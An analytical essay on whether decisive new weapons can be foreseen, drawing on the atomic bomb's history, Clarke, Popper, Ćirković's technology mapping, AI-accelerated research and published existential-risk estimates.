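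The figure of 7,000 years is rough, but 1945 would stand out under any reasonable method. The estimate rests on data for a handful of explosives and assumes that progress was exponential. With a straight-line trend, or without the early gunpowder data, the figure is still more than 3,000 years. The comparison also slightly understates the jump, because it counts the weight of the whole Nagasaki bomb but only the weight of the filling in an ordinary one.

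AI Impacts attributes the size of the jump to the gap between chemical and nuclear energy, which Rutherford and Soddy had measured by 1903. So physicists could have known roughly how big a jump was possible, but not from the history of explosives, because data on gunpowder and TNT contain no information about atomic nuclei.

Forecasters have to choose what to measure before they know which measure the next weapon will make important. Measured by the cost of explosive energy, nuclear weapons were hardly a jump at all. In 2014 dollars, TNT cost about $10,000 a ton in 1920. An extra Nagasaki-type bomb cost about $17,000 per ton of TNT equivalent, or $111,000 if we spread the cost of the Manhattan Project over the nine bombs the United States had built by the end of its 1946 bomb tests. The comparison is unfair to nuclear weapons, since the price of TNT leaves out the rest of an ordinary bomb,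 and AI Impacts calls the evidence weak. Still, an analyst in 1946 who tracked only this cost might have concluded that little had changed, even though energy per kilogram had become far more important because one aircraft could now destroy a city.

Measuring every weapon on one scale does not solve this problem. The Dupuy Institute's *Technological Advancement Lessons from History?* (2020) describes Kott's work as, in many respects, an update of a graph by the military historian Trevor Dupuy. Dupuy had directed the Historical Evaluation and Research Organization's *Historical Trends Related to Weapon Lethality* (1964), a study for the US Army that devised a single index of lethality for everything from hand weapons to nuclear explosives. The study identified 18 major advances, beginning with the long Macedonian pike of about 359 BC. It suggested that the atomic bomb was the only one whose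 invention had by itself changed the balance of power, and that armies usually took 15 to 20 years to adopt a new weapon. The United States used the atomic bomb three weeks after the first test, so a forecaster who had learned general rules from the other 17 advances would have been wrong about the most important one.

Trend forecasts can fail in this way outside weapons too. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) gives the example of protein folding, the problem of working out a protein's shape. Artificial intelligence later achieved results that an analyst in 2010 or 2015, judging by the rate of progress at the time, would not have expected for generations.

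### Nerve and imagination

Because experts know the underlying science, they can sometimes foresee a jump that the trend does not show, but they also make mistakes of their own. The science fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke collected many of these mistakes in *Profiles of the Future* (1962; excerpted at length in Arsov 2025, *Quotes*) and divided them into two types. In a failure of nerve, the forecaster has all the relevant facts but cannot see, or will not accept, what follows from them. In a failure of imagination, the forecaster reasons correctly from the available facts but does not allow for a vital fact that is still undiscovered.

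Clarke called the rejection of the intercontinental missile the greatest failure of nerve in history. Vannevar Bush's advice to leave it "out of our thinking" is the best-known example, but Frederick Lindemann, by then Lord Cherwell, had said much the same in the House of Lords in May 1945. Cherwell worked out in his head that a very long-range rocket would have to be more than 90% fuel. He was right. A rocket's final speed is the speed of its exhaust multiplied by the natural logarithm of its full mass divided by its empty mass. To reach 7 kilometres a second with an exhaust speed of 3, a rocket has to weigh about ten times as much full as empty:

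3 km/s × ln(10.3) ≈ 7 km/s

Cherwell let his listeners conclude that a long-range rocket would be useless because it could carry so little. That was true with ordinary explosives, but Cherwell knew about the Manhattan Project, and a small payload is worth carrying if it can destroy a city. Clarke points out that once the atomic bomb's weight of about five tons was known, anyone could work out that a missile to carry it would need to weigh about 200 tons, compared with 14 tons for the V-2. The Soviet Union built the 200-ton rocket, while the United States almost abandoned long-range rockets for about five years.

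Clarke's own account contains a partial defence of the Americans. By the time the big Soviet rocket was ready, hydrogen bombs had made warheads far lighter, and the Soviet armed forces no longer needed such a large rocket, which was more useful for launching satellites. A government that waited for a better warhead therefore lost less than Clarke implies, though Bush had advised people to stop thinking about the missile, not to wait.

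Clarke's example of a failure of imagination was Rutherford, who had called atomic power "moonshine" without allowing for a reaction that might release more energy than it took to start. The example is imperfect because Rutherford did eventually allow for what he had missed. By 1936 he was telling audiences that slow neutrons opened new possibilities. Robert Millikan, who had declared that humanity could never do any titanic damage, is a clearer example.

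Failures of nerve and failures of imagination have different remedies. Someone else with the same facts can correct a failure of nerve by checking the argument, as the Soviet rocket engineers in effect did. But consulting more experts does little to correct a failure of imagination if none of them has the missing fact. RAND's anonymous questionnaires protected its 82 experts from social pressure, but pooling their answers could not supply a discovery that none of them had made.

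Clarke's remedy was his First Law, which holds that when a distinguished but elderly scientist calls something impossible, he is very probably wrong. This is a fair warning against arrogance, but a forecaster who used it as a rule would accept far too many ideas. Clarke's list of "expected" inventions, which people had imagined long in advance, includes flying machines and submarines, but also death rays, levitation and telepathy. Many distinguished scientists would have dismissed all five in 1890, and so far they would have been right about the last three, if we don't count lasers as death rays.

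Clarke's other list, of "unexpected" discoveries, includes X-rays, transistors and nuclear energy. As far as he knew, nobody had foreseen any of them much in advance. He was wrong about nuclear energy, which Soddy and Wells wrote about decades before anyone could release it, though nobody foresaw fission much in advance. In a longer extract in Fabius Maximus' *Arthur C. Clarke* (2017), Clarke comes closer to identifying what forecasters missed. He says that even scientists who believed in atomic energy would have pictured complicated electrical machines releasing it, and would have laughed at the idea of doing so by bringing two pieces of metal together.

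The Technium's *Expected and Unexpected Inventions* points out that Clarke classed inventions as expected or unexpected by whether they would have baffled a great thinker of the past, not by searching old books for early mentions of them. The essay suggests that people foresee inventions they can picture by analogy, and that the most surprising ones will rest on forces they cannot see. This fits the weapons expected before 1914 rather well, since people could picture a tank as a ship on land and an aeroplane as a bird. But a forecaster learns from this only what kind of thing to worry about, and most of the invisible forces that people have proposed, including those behind telepathy, turned out not to exist.

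### Popper and the wheel

Clarke also thought that breakthroughs can never be anticipated, because of what they are. Two philosophers tried to prove something like this.

Karl Popper set out his argument in the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), a book against theories, such as Marxism, that claim to know where history is heading. In outline it runs:

1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
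2. Nobody can predict by rational or scientific methods how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. Therefore nobody can predict the future course of history.

Popper's argument depends mainly on its second step. His reason for that step is that people cannot know today what they will discover only tomorrow, because it would then already be today's knowledge. He also argued that no predictor, human or machine, can calculate its own future results before it reaches them.

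Alasdair MacIntyre gave a more vivid version in *After Virtue* (1981). He imagined someone in the Stone Age predicting that somebody will invent the wheel within ten years. A companion asks what a wheel is. The forecaster describes the rim, the spokes and the hub, and then realises that nobody is going to invent the wheel, because he has just done it. The argument is:

1. To predict the invention of the wheel, a person must say what a wheel is.
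2. To say what a wheel is for the first time is to invent it.
3. A person cannot predict as a future event something that has already happened.
4. Therefore nobody can predict the invention of the wheel, or any other invention that consists of a radically new concept.

MacIntyre's first step is too strong if he means every kind of prediction. The forecaster could have said that somebody would find a way to move heavy loads without dragging them, which describes what the invention will do but not how. Wells did the same in 1914 when he predicted atomic bombs without inventing one. The second step works for a concept but not for a working machine. Once Szilard had thought of the neutron chain reaction, it was too late to predict that someone would think of it, but people could still predict a bomb that used it, since nobody dropped one for almost twelve years.

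The arguments show that nobody in 1920 could have given a full account of fission as a discovery still to come, but they leave open whether someone could have foreseen nuclear weapons before 1945. Once someone has the concept, the rest of the work can take years or decades, and forecasters can use that time, which was about half a century for the long-range rocket.

The arguments also don't rule out predicting that discoveries will continue. An official can estimate how many patents inventors will file next year without knowing what is in them, and Kott's expectation of further disruptions is the same kind of forecast. Popper himself accepted that social scientists could predict what would happen under stated conditions.

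Physics can also set limits on inventions that nobody has thought of. Einstein's 1905 work on mass and energy implies that a kilogram of matter can release no more than the energy of about 21 million tons of TNT, whatever the mechanism. Fission releases about a thousandth of that. A physicist in 1920 could have calculated this limit without knowing whether anyone would ever get near it.

### Exploratory engineering

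Exploratory engineering is an attempt to use that freedom systematically. In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, the astronomer Ćirković follows Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg in defining it as the art of working out which techniques are compatible with known physics and which of those human scientists could plausibly reach. The engineer sketches a device that obeys well-tested physical laws and calculates whether it would work even if some of the numbers turned out worse than expected, leaving the question of how to manufacture it for later.

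Spaceflight is probably the best historical example. Clarke says that Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, Robert Goddard and Hermann Oberth worked out its fundamental equations and principles years, and often decades, before eminent scientists stopped ridiculing the idea. None of them could have built a Moon rocket at the time, but a reader who followed their calculations would have had better grounds for expecting one than an expert who looked at existing rockets.

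Exploratory engineering can anticipate weapons that trend extrapolation misses, because it does not assume that the next device will resemble the last. It also depends less on an expert's sense of what sounds absurd. But it requires the underlying physics to be known. An exploratory engineer in 1920 could have designed a large rocket on paper, but not a fission bomb, because neither the neutron nor fission had been discovered. The method also gives no date for when a device will be built, and little indication of whether anyone will want to pay for it.

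### Ćirković's map

Ćirković wants to apply this way of thinking to the whole technology tree. He objects that Bostrom treats invention as a nearly random draw from the urn and then asks how to police whatever comes out. He thinks it would make more sense to look into the urn, find the black balls and leave them there. Researchers would first map which technologies lead to which others, then mark the branches that endanger civilisation. Governments might eventually suppress some of those branches, but he thinks the map would be worth having even if they did not.

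Bostrom wrote that giving up technologies, as a general policy, "looks exceedingly unpromising". Ćirković answers with a story about his car, which broke down one morning. A modern car has tens of thousands of parts, so repairing it also looks exceedingly unpromising to someone who knows nothing about them. The owner takes the car to a mechanic rather than replacing every part or demanding constant surveillance of them all. The mechanic relies on a compact mental map of which groups of parts do what and which are most likely to fail, without having memorised the manufacturer's documents.

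This is a good argument that a map can be useful before it is complete. A rough map showing which fields of biology lead towards easily made pathogens, for example, could help a government decide where to be careful. But the mechanic's map exists because engineers designed every part of the car and mechanics have repaired thousands like it. Nobody designed the technology tree or has seen the parts of it that matter here.

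Ćirković raises a version of this objection himself. If nobody has predicted a technology, he argues, its links to existing knowledge must be weak and indirect, so it will be among the hardest to map. He adds that some of the worst dangers may be social, such as advances in neurotechnology that distort public debate, and that modelling these could be prohibitively difficult.

Ćirković replies that people have often declared things impossible that later became routine. Auguste Comte thought nobody would ever learn what distant stars are made of. Orville Wright thought no aeroplane would fly from New York to Paris, and John von Neumann suggested in 1949 that computers were reaching their limits. Ćirković concludes that anyone who calls the map impossible must prove it, though he concedes this does not show that the problem can be solved.

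His first example better supports the other side. Comte was wrong because physicists later learned to identify elements by the light they give off, and Clarke used the case to illustrate a failure of imagination. A map of astronomical methods drawn in 1835 would have missed this method, as Comte did. The burden of proof also depends on what the map is for. A cheap research project can reasonably start without proof that it will succeed, but a government that wants to rely on the map instead of stronger policing needs evidence that the map would show the dangerous branches.

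The techniques Ćirković suggests do not provide this evidence. One is to score and combine existing methods, such as Delphi surveys, patent analysis and computer simulation, using mathematics that allows for vague or conflicting judgements. This could produce a better summary of what people already suspect, but no search of a 1930 patent database would have found fission.

### The map in 1930

Suppose a well-funded team of physicists had drawn the map in 1930. They would have known that nuclei held enormous energy, and that breaking up the heaviest elements or fusing hydrogen could release some of it. They might even have included the neutron with a question mark, since Rutherford had suggested in 1920 that such a particle might exist.

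They could not have drawn the link between these facts and a bomb. An accurate map would have shown a branch leading to an enormously powerful weapon, with a step missing in the middle. From that branch, governments would still have known to watch for any way of making one nuclear reaction set off others. A team that kept the map up to date could then have filled in much of the gap in 1934, when Szilard described how neutrons might do this.

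The team would have had trouble knowing how seriously to take this branch. The map would also have included speeding up radioactive decay, which offered a similar prize and had a similar missing step, but never worked. Even if the team had correctly guessed in 1930 that a nuclear bomb was possible, they could not have told whether it was a black ball, because whether it could be built on a kitchen table or needed a vast factory depended on facts about uranium that physicists learned only in 1939 and 1940.

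### Would the map spread the danger?

A map of dangerous technologies would also help anyone looking for a weapon to develop. Ćirković says that ethical analysis should accompany the mapping, but he does not say who should be allowed to see the results. As MacIntyre's example of the wheel shows, the more exactly the mapmakers describe an undiscovered weapon, the more of it they have already invented. A vaguer description is safer but gives a government less to act on.

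How much this matters depends on how hard the weapon is to build once the idea is known. The main obstacle to building an atomic bomb was getting the fissile material, so a published sketch of the principle would not have given a small group a bomb. It could still have started a race between states, as the French paper on fission neutrons helped to do in 1939. For a weapon like Bostrom's easy nukes, which anyone could make once they knew how, the idea is nearly all that is needed, so the map would be most dangerous where people most needed it.

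The mapmakers could keep those branches secret, as the Admiralty did with Szilard's patent, but that secrecy kept the idea from British air-raid planners as well as from Germany. Publishing the map without the dangerous branches might not hide them. Missing names in the physics journals had alerted Soviet scientists to the American bomb project, and a blank area in a detailed map would give a careful reader a similar clue.

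## Is weapons technology nearly complete?

In 1930, people knew that atoms contained energy but not how to release it. Many people assume there is no similar gap in knowledge about weapons today. They think people already know or have imagined every destructive technology that matters, and that the remaining work is to make those technologies cheaper, smaller and more accurate.

The phrase "know or have imagined" could mean that every class of weapon as consequential as nuclear weapons already exists, or that new classes may yet be built but someone has already described them, as physicists have described antimatter bombs. The second claim is easier to defend but much less reassuring. Wells described nuclear weapons in *The World Set Free* in 1914, and this gave no government any useful warning.

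### The laws of ordinary matter

The best support for the stricter claim comes from physics. Since 2010 the physicist Sean Carroll has argued that the laws underlying everyday life are completely known. He means the laws governing the particles and forces that make up people, rocks, air and everything else we handle. He thinks physics as a whole is unfinished, since nobody knows what dark matter is or what happens inside a black hole.

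His argument relies on quantum field theory, the mathematical framework of particle physics. In this theory, if an unknown particle could push noticeably on the electrons or nuclei in ordinary matter, then smashing electrons or nuclei together would sometimes create it. Physicists have done this for decades, at energies far above anything in daily life. They would have found the particle by now unless it is too heavy, too short-lived or too weakly interacting to matter to us. Every force also has its own particle, so the same reasoning almost rules out undiscovered forces of the kind people once suggested to explain telepathy.

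Nobody could have argued like this in 1930. Neutrons make up about half the mass of ordinary matter, and nobody had yet detected one.

### How much energy is left to release

Physics also limits how much energy a kilogram of anything can release.

| Source of energy | Energy per kilogram (TNT = 1) |
|---|---|
| Hydrogen burning in pure oxygen | About 3 |
| The most efficient hydrogen bombs, counting the whole weapon | About 5 million |
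| Fission of every nucleus in uranium-235 | Nearly 20 million |
| Fusion of deuterium and tritium, the heavy forms of hydrogen | About 80 million |
| Fusion of ordinary hydrogen into helium, as in the Sun | About 150 million |
| Complete conversion of mass into energy | About 21 billion |

Between 1940 and 1960, weapon designers increased the energy released per kilogram of weapon by a factor of several million. A weapon that converted all its mass to energy would increase it by only another factor of about 4,000, and nobody knows how to build one. The only proven way to convert all of a substance's mass is to combine it with antimatter. There are no usable natural deposits of antimatter, making it takes far more energy than it releases, and physicists have made only billionths of a gram. In the early 1980s, Valery Rubakov and Curtis Callan calculated that a magnetic monopole, a hypothetical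 particle with a single magnetic pole, could make protons break up and release most of their energy, but nobody has found one.

Armed forces also have little use for more energy, since a bomb ten times as powerful damages less than five times the area. The Soviet Union tested a 50-megaton bomb, the largest ever, in 1961. Afterwards, both superpowers mostly chose smaller warheads and more accurate missiles.

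The weak point in this argument is that a black ball could be less powerful than a hydrogen bomb and much easier to make. The table has a wide gap between 3 and 5,000,000 where such a weapon might fit, and physicists have explored that range. Some atomic nuclei can store energy for years in an excited state, and one form of hafnium holds about 300,000 times as much energy per kilogram as TNT. In the late 1990s a group in Texas reported that it could trigger the release of this energy with a dental X-ray machine. Other laboratories tried with far stronger X-rays and saw no effect.

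### Eighty years without another

No class of weapon as consequential as nuclear weapons has appeared since 1945, though governments have been trying to find better weapons. In 2016 the United States spent $78.1 billion on military research and development, over seven times the combined total of all the other members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. The figure comes from *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper by staff of the AI company OpenAI.

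Several weapons that officials expected to be revolutionary have disappointed. *On Optimism About New Military Technologies*, an article in the Texas National Security Review, describes some American examples. The US Navy spent about $500 million over fifteen years on a rail gun, which fires projectiles with electromagnetic force instead of an explosive charge. It cancelled the programme in 2021, partly because the barrels wore out too fast and ships could not supply enough electricity. Sheila Widnall, a former secretary of the air force, thought that a missile-destroying laser carried in a Boeing 747 might rank with the atomic bomb. The Pentagon mothballed it in 2011, after the defence secretary pointed out that the aircraft would have to circle slowly inside enemy airspace.

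These failures are weaker evidence than they seem that weapons technology is nearly complete. A rail gun is an improved gun, so its failure is evidence about refining existing weapons and very little evidence about new classes of weapon. The article also cites Amara's law, the futurist Roy Amara's observation that people overestimate what a technology will do in the short run and underestimate it in the long run. Submarines looked as unpromising to Wells in 1901 as laser weapons did to many people in 2011.

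Economists have a more general reason to think that discoveries are running out. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Nicholas Bloom and colleagues divided the growth in various technologies by the number of researchers working on them. They found that doubling the number of transistors on a chip took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. Across the American economy, progress per researcher was halving about every 13 years. If weapons research follows the same pattern, earlier generations have already made the easy discoveries.

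But Bloom and colleagues mostly measured how hard it is to keep a known quantity rising, such as transistors per chip or wheat yields. That is a poor guide to discoveries like fission, which did not improve on anything. Hahn and Strassmann found it with equipment that fitted on a table. Lower productivity per researcher also need not mean less progress, because companies can hire more researchers. Chip companies did this, which is why the number of transistors on a chip kept doubling for decades.

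### Michelson's mistake

In July 1894 the American physicist Albert Michelson told an audience in Chicago that "most of the grand underlying principles have been firmly established". He thought future physicists would mainly apply those principles and measure things more exactly. Sixteen months later Wilhelm Röntgen discovered X-rays, and early in 1896 Henri Becquerel discovered radioactivity. Within ten years of Michelson's speech, Rutherford and Soddy had worked out that atoms contain far more energy than any explosive.

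Michelson was more careful than the people who quote him usually suggest. He began by saying that it is never safe to assume that physics has no more marvels in store. Physics in 1894 also had a large and visible gap, since nobody could explain what had kept the Sun hot for as long as geologists believed the Earth had existed. The known gaps today are mostly in areas like the early universe, far from anything a weapon designer could use. Michelson's story is a good reason for modesty, but it does not refute Carroll, who has an argument about which particles could have escaped notice, whereas Michelson had an impression that physics was nearly finished.

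A better objection is that Carroll's argument is about laws, and knowing the laws does not tell anyone which devices, including weapons, they allow. Einstein described the process behind the laser in 1917, but nobody built one until 1960. A stretch of DNA only 100 letters long can have about 10^60 different sequences, some ten billion times the number of atoms in the Earth. The same well-known laws govern all of them, yet nobody can use those laws to calculate what most of the sequences would do in a living body.

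Pruet and colleagues point out that some of the most important recent disruptions were surprises, such as the gene-editing tool CRISPR and quantum algorithms that could break widely used codes. Neither required new laws of physics. Peter Shor published the best-known of these algorithms in 1994, using quantum mechanics that was nearly seventy years old.

The objection that weapons technology is nearly complete is much stronger for some kinds of weapon than for others. Only a few kinds of reaction release a lot of energy, and physicists have measured the masses of thousands of nuclei, so they can calculate how much energy a proposed reaction would release. Noddack's readers in 1934 had some of those masses but knew very little about what heavy nuclei could do. A completely new source of explosive energy now seems unlikely. The objection is weaker for biological and computer weapons, because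 nobody has a comparable record of everything a gene or a program can do.

### Harm that needs little energy

The energy limits apply only to weapons that supply their own energy. When American bombers burned Tokyo in March 1945, most of the heat came from the city's own wood. An attacker using a pathogen has to supply even less, since the victims' bodies provide the energy and materials to make more of it. Ron Sender and colleagues estimated in 2021 that all the coronavirus particles in the world's infected people at any one time weighed between 0.1 and 10 kilograms in total. The World Health Organization estimates that the pandemic led to about 15 million deaths in two years.

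Software can also copy itself. In June 2017 Russian military hackers released NotPetya, a program that spread from Ukraine through company networks around the world and wiped the computers it reached. The program cost almost nothing to copy, yet American officials put the damage at about $10 billion. That is still far below Bostrom's threshold, which is harm as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population.

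Nielsen (2024), in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, uses "recipes for ruin" to mean cheap, simple instructions that would let a small group do catastrophic damage. One of his worries is an artificial self-replicator that consumes its surroundings. He argues that something like this has happened at least twice, when life began and when microbes filled the atmosphere with oxygen. Both happened very slowly, so they show that a replicator can transform a planet, but not that anyone could design one to do it quickly. An experiment he mentions, in which researchers accidentally made mousepox far deadlier, is more worrying in practice.

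Nielsen thinks somebody will probably discover a recipe for ruin if present institutions continue, but he chooses not to argue for this in detail, which he says would mean conveying an entire culture. He suspects that people's views depend largely on their training. Physicists and chemists have a feel for how much potential lies hidden in matter, and economists generally do not. That difference may explain the disagreement, but it doesn't show who is right, because physicists may have learned from the history of their subject to expect too many surprises from nature.

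Defenders of the looser claim can fairly reply that none of this is new. Generals and novelists were writing about germ warfare before 1914. In the same summer as Michelson's speech, Wells published a story about an anarchist who steals what he believes is cholera. Even MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), who expect a flood of dangerous inventions, mostly list familiar ideas in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*: engineered pathogens, swarms of insect-sized drones, much larger nuclear arsenals, and machines that assemble products atom by atom. They also mention, necessarily without examples, technologies that nobody has concretely anticipated.

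For the same reason, their list is poor evidence that someone has already thought of every important weapon. Any list of future weapons contains only those that somebody has imagined, whether or not others are possible. If MacIntyre's Stone Age forecaster had listed every known way of moving a load, the list would not have included the wheel.

### A gap of eighty years

Earlier gaps make the long gap since 1945 less convincing as evidence that weapons technology is nearly complete. Gunpowder reached European battlefields in the 1300s. Someone in 1900 could have pointed out that no new class of comparable importance had appeared for more than five centuries, although chemists had made much better explosives. That person would have had a far longer record to cite than we do, but would have been wrong within fifty years. If new classes as important as nuclear weapons arrived at random about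 once a century, a gap of at least 81 years would occur about 44% of the time.

The gap may also have causes other than a lack of things to discover. StrategyPage suggests that military technology changed less dramatically between 1952 and 1982 because nuclear weapons discouraged the wars between major powers that speed up weapons development. This is plausible for tanks and aircraft but less convincing for a new class of weapon, because the superpowers funded research on almost anything that promised an advantage during the Cold War.

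According to the same column, the technologies of each date it covers were mostly known in theory thirty years earlier. That is a reasonable description of 1892 and 1922. But in 1922 nobody knew of the neutron or fission, and in 1952 the United States tested its first full-scale hydrogen bomb. "Mostly" is accurate even for that period, just as the imaginary panel of 1920 would have been mostly right about the weapons of 1945.

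On this evidence, the stricter claim is probably right about explosives and unproven about almost everything else.

### Could AI speed up the search?

How fast people discover things is a separate question from how much is left to discover. Faster research would bring known weapons sooner, and if there are weapons nobody has thought of yet, it would bring those sooner too.

MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that AI could produce a century of technological progress in less than ten years. Human research effort worldwide grows by less than 5% a year, while they estimated in March 2025 that the research capacity of AI systems was growing at least 25-fold a year, because companies were adding computers and the same computers could run more and better systems. They argue that once AI does as much of the thinking in research as people do, total research effort will grow at a rate closer to that of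 AI.

Their calculation allows for the diminishing returns that Bloom and colleagues found. Because each advance takes more work than the last, making a century of progress in a decade would require about 600 times as much research effort by the end of the decade, rather than ten times. In their conservative scenario, AI research effort grows ten-million-fold in the decade after it matches human effort. The amount of thinking available could therefore fall far short of this projection and still be enough.

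It leaves less margin for experiments, which AI cannot speed up just by thinking harder. MacAskill and Moorhouse allow for slow experiments and scarce equipment by requiring ten times more thinking, but that number is an assumption, and more thinking would not shorten some delays. They reply that average progress could still be very fast if mathematics, computing and simulation advanced rapidly. That would matter a great deal for breaking codes and attacking networks, but it might matter much less for weapons that need laboratory testing or factory production.

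Faster progress on a known problem could upset a military balance without any new class of weapon. Pruet and colleagues imagine that by 2030 AI has sped up progress in undersea sensing tenfold. By 2040, before the last of America's twelve planned Columbia-class submarines first deploys, the science of finding submarines would be fifty years beyond where planners had expected it to be at the end of that submarine's life. Each side might then again have reason to fire its missiles first. The example is an illustration, not a forecast, and Pruet and colleagues say there are still very few measurements of AI's effect on science.

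Jim Mitre of RAND told a US Senate subcommittee in March 2025 that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that at least matches humans across a wide range of mental tasks, might suddenly produce a decisive "wonder weapon". In *Artificial General Intelligence’s Five Hard National Security Problems*, Mitre (2025) gives the example of a cyberattack so thorough that the victim could not launch one in return. He also says that in military history, adopting a technology well has usually mattered more than inventing it first. The atomic bomb is an exception, since the United States built it first and used it within three weeks of the first test.

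Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) gives an example of AI making a militarily relevant discovery. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview model, working with one researcher, found a weakness in HAWK, a method designed to prove who sent a message and to resist attacks by quantum computers. HAWK had survived two years of expert review as a possible US standard. The work took about 60 hours and $100,000 of computing. The attack made the smallest version of HAWK about 67 million times easier to break, although larger versions remained impractical to attack and nobody was using HAWK yet. Its designers confirmed the result and withdrew HAWK from the standards competition the next day, according to The Hacker News (2026).

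The discovery closely resembles the missing step on the map of 1930. Mathematicians had already proved that an attack would be possible if someone could efficiently find a certain hidden symmetry, but they did not know whether anyone could. One of the AI agents working on the problem rejected the crucial idea as infeasible, and a second agent made it work. Human experts have also found serious flaws late in such competitions, as when another candidate, SIKE, turned out to be breakable in an hour on a laptop. The HAWK result was new in how little time and specialist knowledge it took, since the researcher was not an expert in that branch of cryptography.

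Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026), however, found no significant speed-up in AI progress at Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, even though AI was writing most of its production code. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes.

The two companies' findings are compatible, because Anthropic described one discovery and Google measured the average pace of a whole laboratory. AI can solve a hard problem in days while overall progress depends on how quickly a company can add computers and run experiments. Google's average is the better guide to whether a century of progress will happen in a decade. For weapons, though, a single discovery such as fission can matter more than the average.

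The history of the atomic bomb suggests that AI would be most likely to remove delays in working out what is possible. Fermi's group had split uranium four years before anyone realised it, and physicists needed over a year more to see that a bomb might take only kilograms of uranium-235. Better reasoning and a few cheap experiments could have shortened both delays to months. Building the factories and the bombs took about three more years, and better reasoning would have saved much less time there. A weapon that needs factories on that scale might still give other governments some warning, but a pathogen or a piece of software might not.

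## What probability should be given to a weapon nobody has thought of?

Few people have put a number on the danger from technologies that nobody can yet describe. The two best-known estimates, both for the next hundred years, differ by a factor of about thirty. Both cover far more than weapons and are based on the observation that people have repeatedly failed to foresee serious dangers.

### The list of 1930

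In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord illustrates this with a thought experiment. He imagines asking the leading scientists of 1930 to list the existential risks of the next hundred years, meaning dangers that could kill everyone or permanently ruin humanity's prospects. He thinks they would have missed most of the risks in his book, especially those that people create.

Ord explains in a footnote why scientists in 1930 would have missed so many of today's risks. Nobody discovered fission until 1938. He dates the first genetic engineering, which might one day produce a worse pandemic than nature does, to the 1960s. Nobody had built an electronic computer by 1930, and scientists did not seriously discuss artificial intelligence until the 1950s. The idea that burning coal could warm the planet went back to 1896, but it gained support only in the 1960s and wide recognition in the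 1980s. Given this record, today's scientists may be missing just as many risks.

The thought experiment is convincing about what a committee would have written in 1930, but less convincing about what people had already thought of. Atomic bombs had appeared in print by 1914, in Wells's *The World Set Free*. In 1925 governments signed the Geneva Protocol, which banned germ warfare. In Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.*, first performed in 1921, artificial workers called robots wipe out almost the whole human race. All four dangers in Ord's footnote had appeared in print in some form by 1930. Respected scientists would probably still have left most of them off the list. Robert Millikan, for example, dismissed the "hobgoblin" of atomic energy.

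Strictly speaking, none of Ord's examples is a catastrophic danger that nobody had thought of. In 1930, people had the ideas but lacked a working mechanism. The next important weapon may likewise be in a novel already, so it is more useful to ask what probability to give a weapon that nobody yet knows how to make.

### Estimates for the next hundred years

Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from "unforeseen anthropogenic risks", meaning new dangers that people create, at about 1 in 30. He gives the same figure for engineered pandemics and 1 in 1,000 for nuclear war.

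Ord defended the number in an interview by Wiblin, Koehler and Harris (2020), *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures*. He did not want to go lower because people had discovered so many of the known risks so recently. He admitted he was less able to explain why he had not gone higher. When an interviewer suggested that a hundred years is a short time, Ord agreed and added that there was a decent chance people would get better at managing all such risks.

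Pamlin and Armstrong (2015), in *Twelve risks that threaten human civilisation*, give "unknown consequences" a probability of 0.1%. Their examples, few of which are weapons, include a pollutant that makes everyone sterile, computer games so addictive that people would rather die than stop, and radio messages that attract hostile aliens. Each sounds very unlikely, but they argue that many unlikely dangers can add up to a substantial one. They also warn against dismissing a risk because it sounds absurd, since many of today's risks would have sounded absurd in the past. They add that when experts give such a danger a tiny probability, most of the real risk comes from the chance that the experts' overall understanding is wrong.

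Pamlin and Armstrong give unknown dangers a much lower probability than Ord does, but like him they rank these dangers near the top. They consider a catastrophe from unknown dangers ten times as likely as one from synthetic biology, and only artificial intelligence might rank higher.

Ord says that each of his estimates could easily be three times too high or too low, which would put the probability for unforeseen risks between 1 in 90 and 1 in 10. Pamlin and Armstrong's figure is well outside that range. Michael Aird (2020), in *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates*, was surprised that Ord's range was so narrow for such a subject and that he ranked unforeseen risks so far above nuclear war and climate change.

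Hardly anyone else has offered a figure. In 2018 Thomas Rowe and Simon Beard surveyed the published estimates of existential risk and found only one for unknown dangers, Pamlin and Armstrong's.

A newer source allows an indirect estimate. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* describes a tournament held from June to October 2022. It brought together specialists and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-range predictions, to estimate the risks from nuclear weapons, disease and AI. The organisers did not ask about unknown causes. But they did ask for the total risk separately, so we can subtract the named causes from it. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, gives these median forecasts by superforecasters for the period to 2100:

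| Cause | More than 10% of people die within five years | Fewer than 5,000 people survive |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 2.13% | 0.38% |
| Nuclear weapons | 4% | 0.074% |
| Engineered and natural pathogens | 1.8% | 0.012% |
| Non-human causes, such as asteroids | 0.05% | 0.0043% |
| Sum of the named causes | 7.98% | 0.47% |
| Total risk, asked separately | 9.05% | 1% |
| Left over | About 1.1% | About 0.5% |

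The leftover for near-extinction falls between Pamlin and Armstrong's 0.1% and Ord's 3.3%, but it isn't a reliable estimate of the risk from unknown causes. If a few people give very high answers, the median total can easily exceed the sum of the medians even when nobody is thinking of unknown causes. The leftover also includes known dangers that have no row of their own, such as climate change.

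None of these figures is the probability of a black ball. Ord counts only catastrophes from which humanity never recovers, so a new weapon that killed a fifth of the world's people might not qualify, although it would exceed Bostrom's threshold of 15%.

### Are newer dangers worse?

A more ambitious version of the inductive argument extends a pattern in Ord's estimates. He gives an asteroid or comet 1 chance in a million, a supervolcano 1 in 10,000, nuclear war 1 in 1,000, engineered pandemics 1 in 30 and AI 1 in 10. His estimates are higher for the newer dangers. If this pattern continues, the dangers nobody has discovered yet will be worse still.

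The argument works better if it refers to when a danger came into existence, because the pattern does not really follow the order of discovery. Scientists confirmed only in 1960 that asteroids cause impact craters, and nobody made a good case that one had killed the dinosaurs until 1980. That was 35 years after Hiroshima, yet asteroids come near the bottom of Ord's list. Asteroids have always been there, while nuclear weapons and engineered pathogens depend on recent technology.

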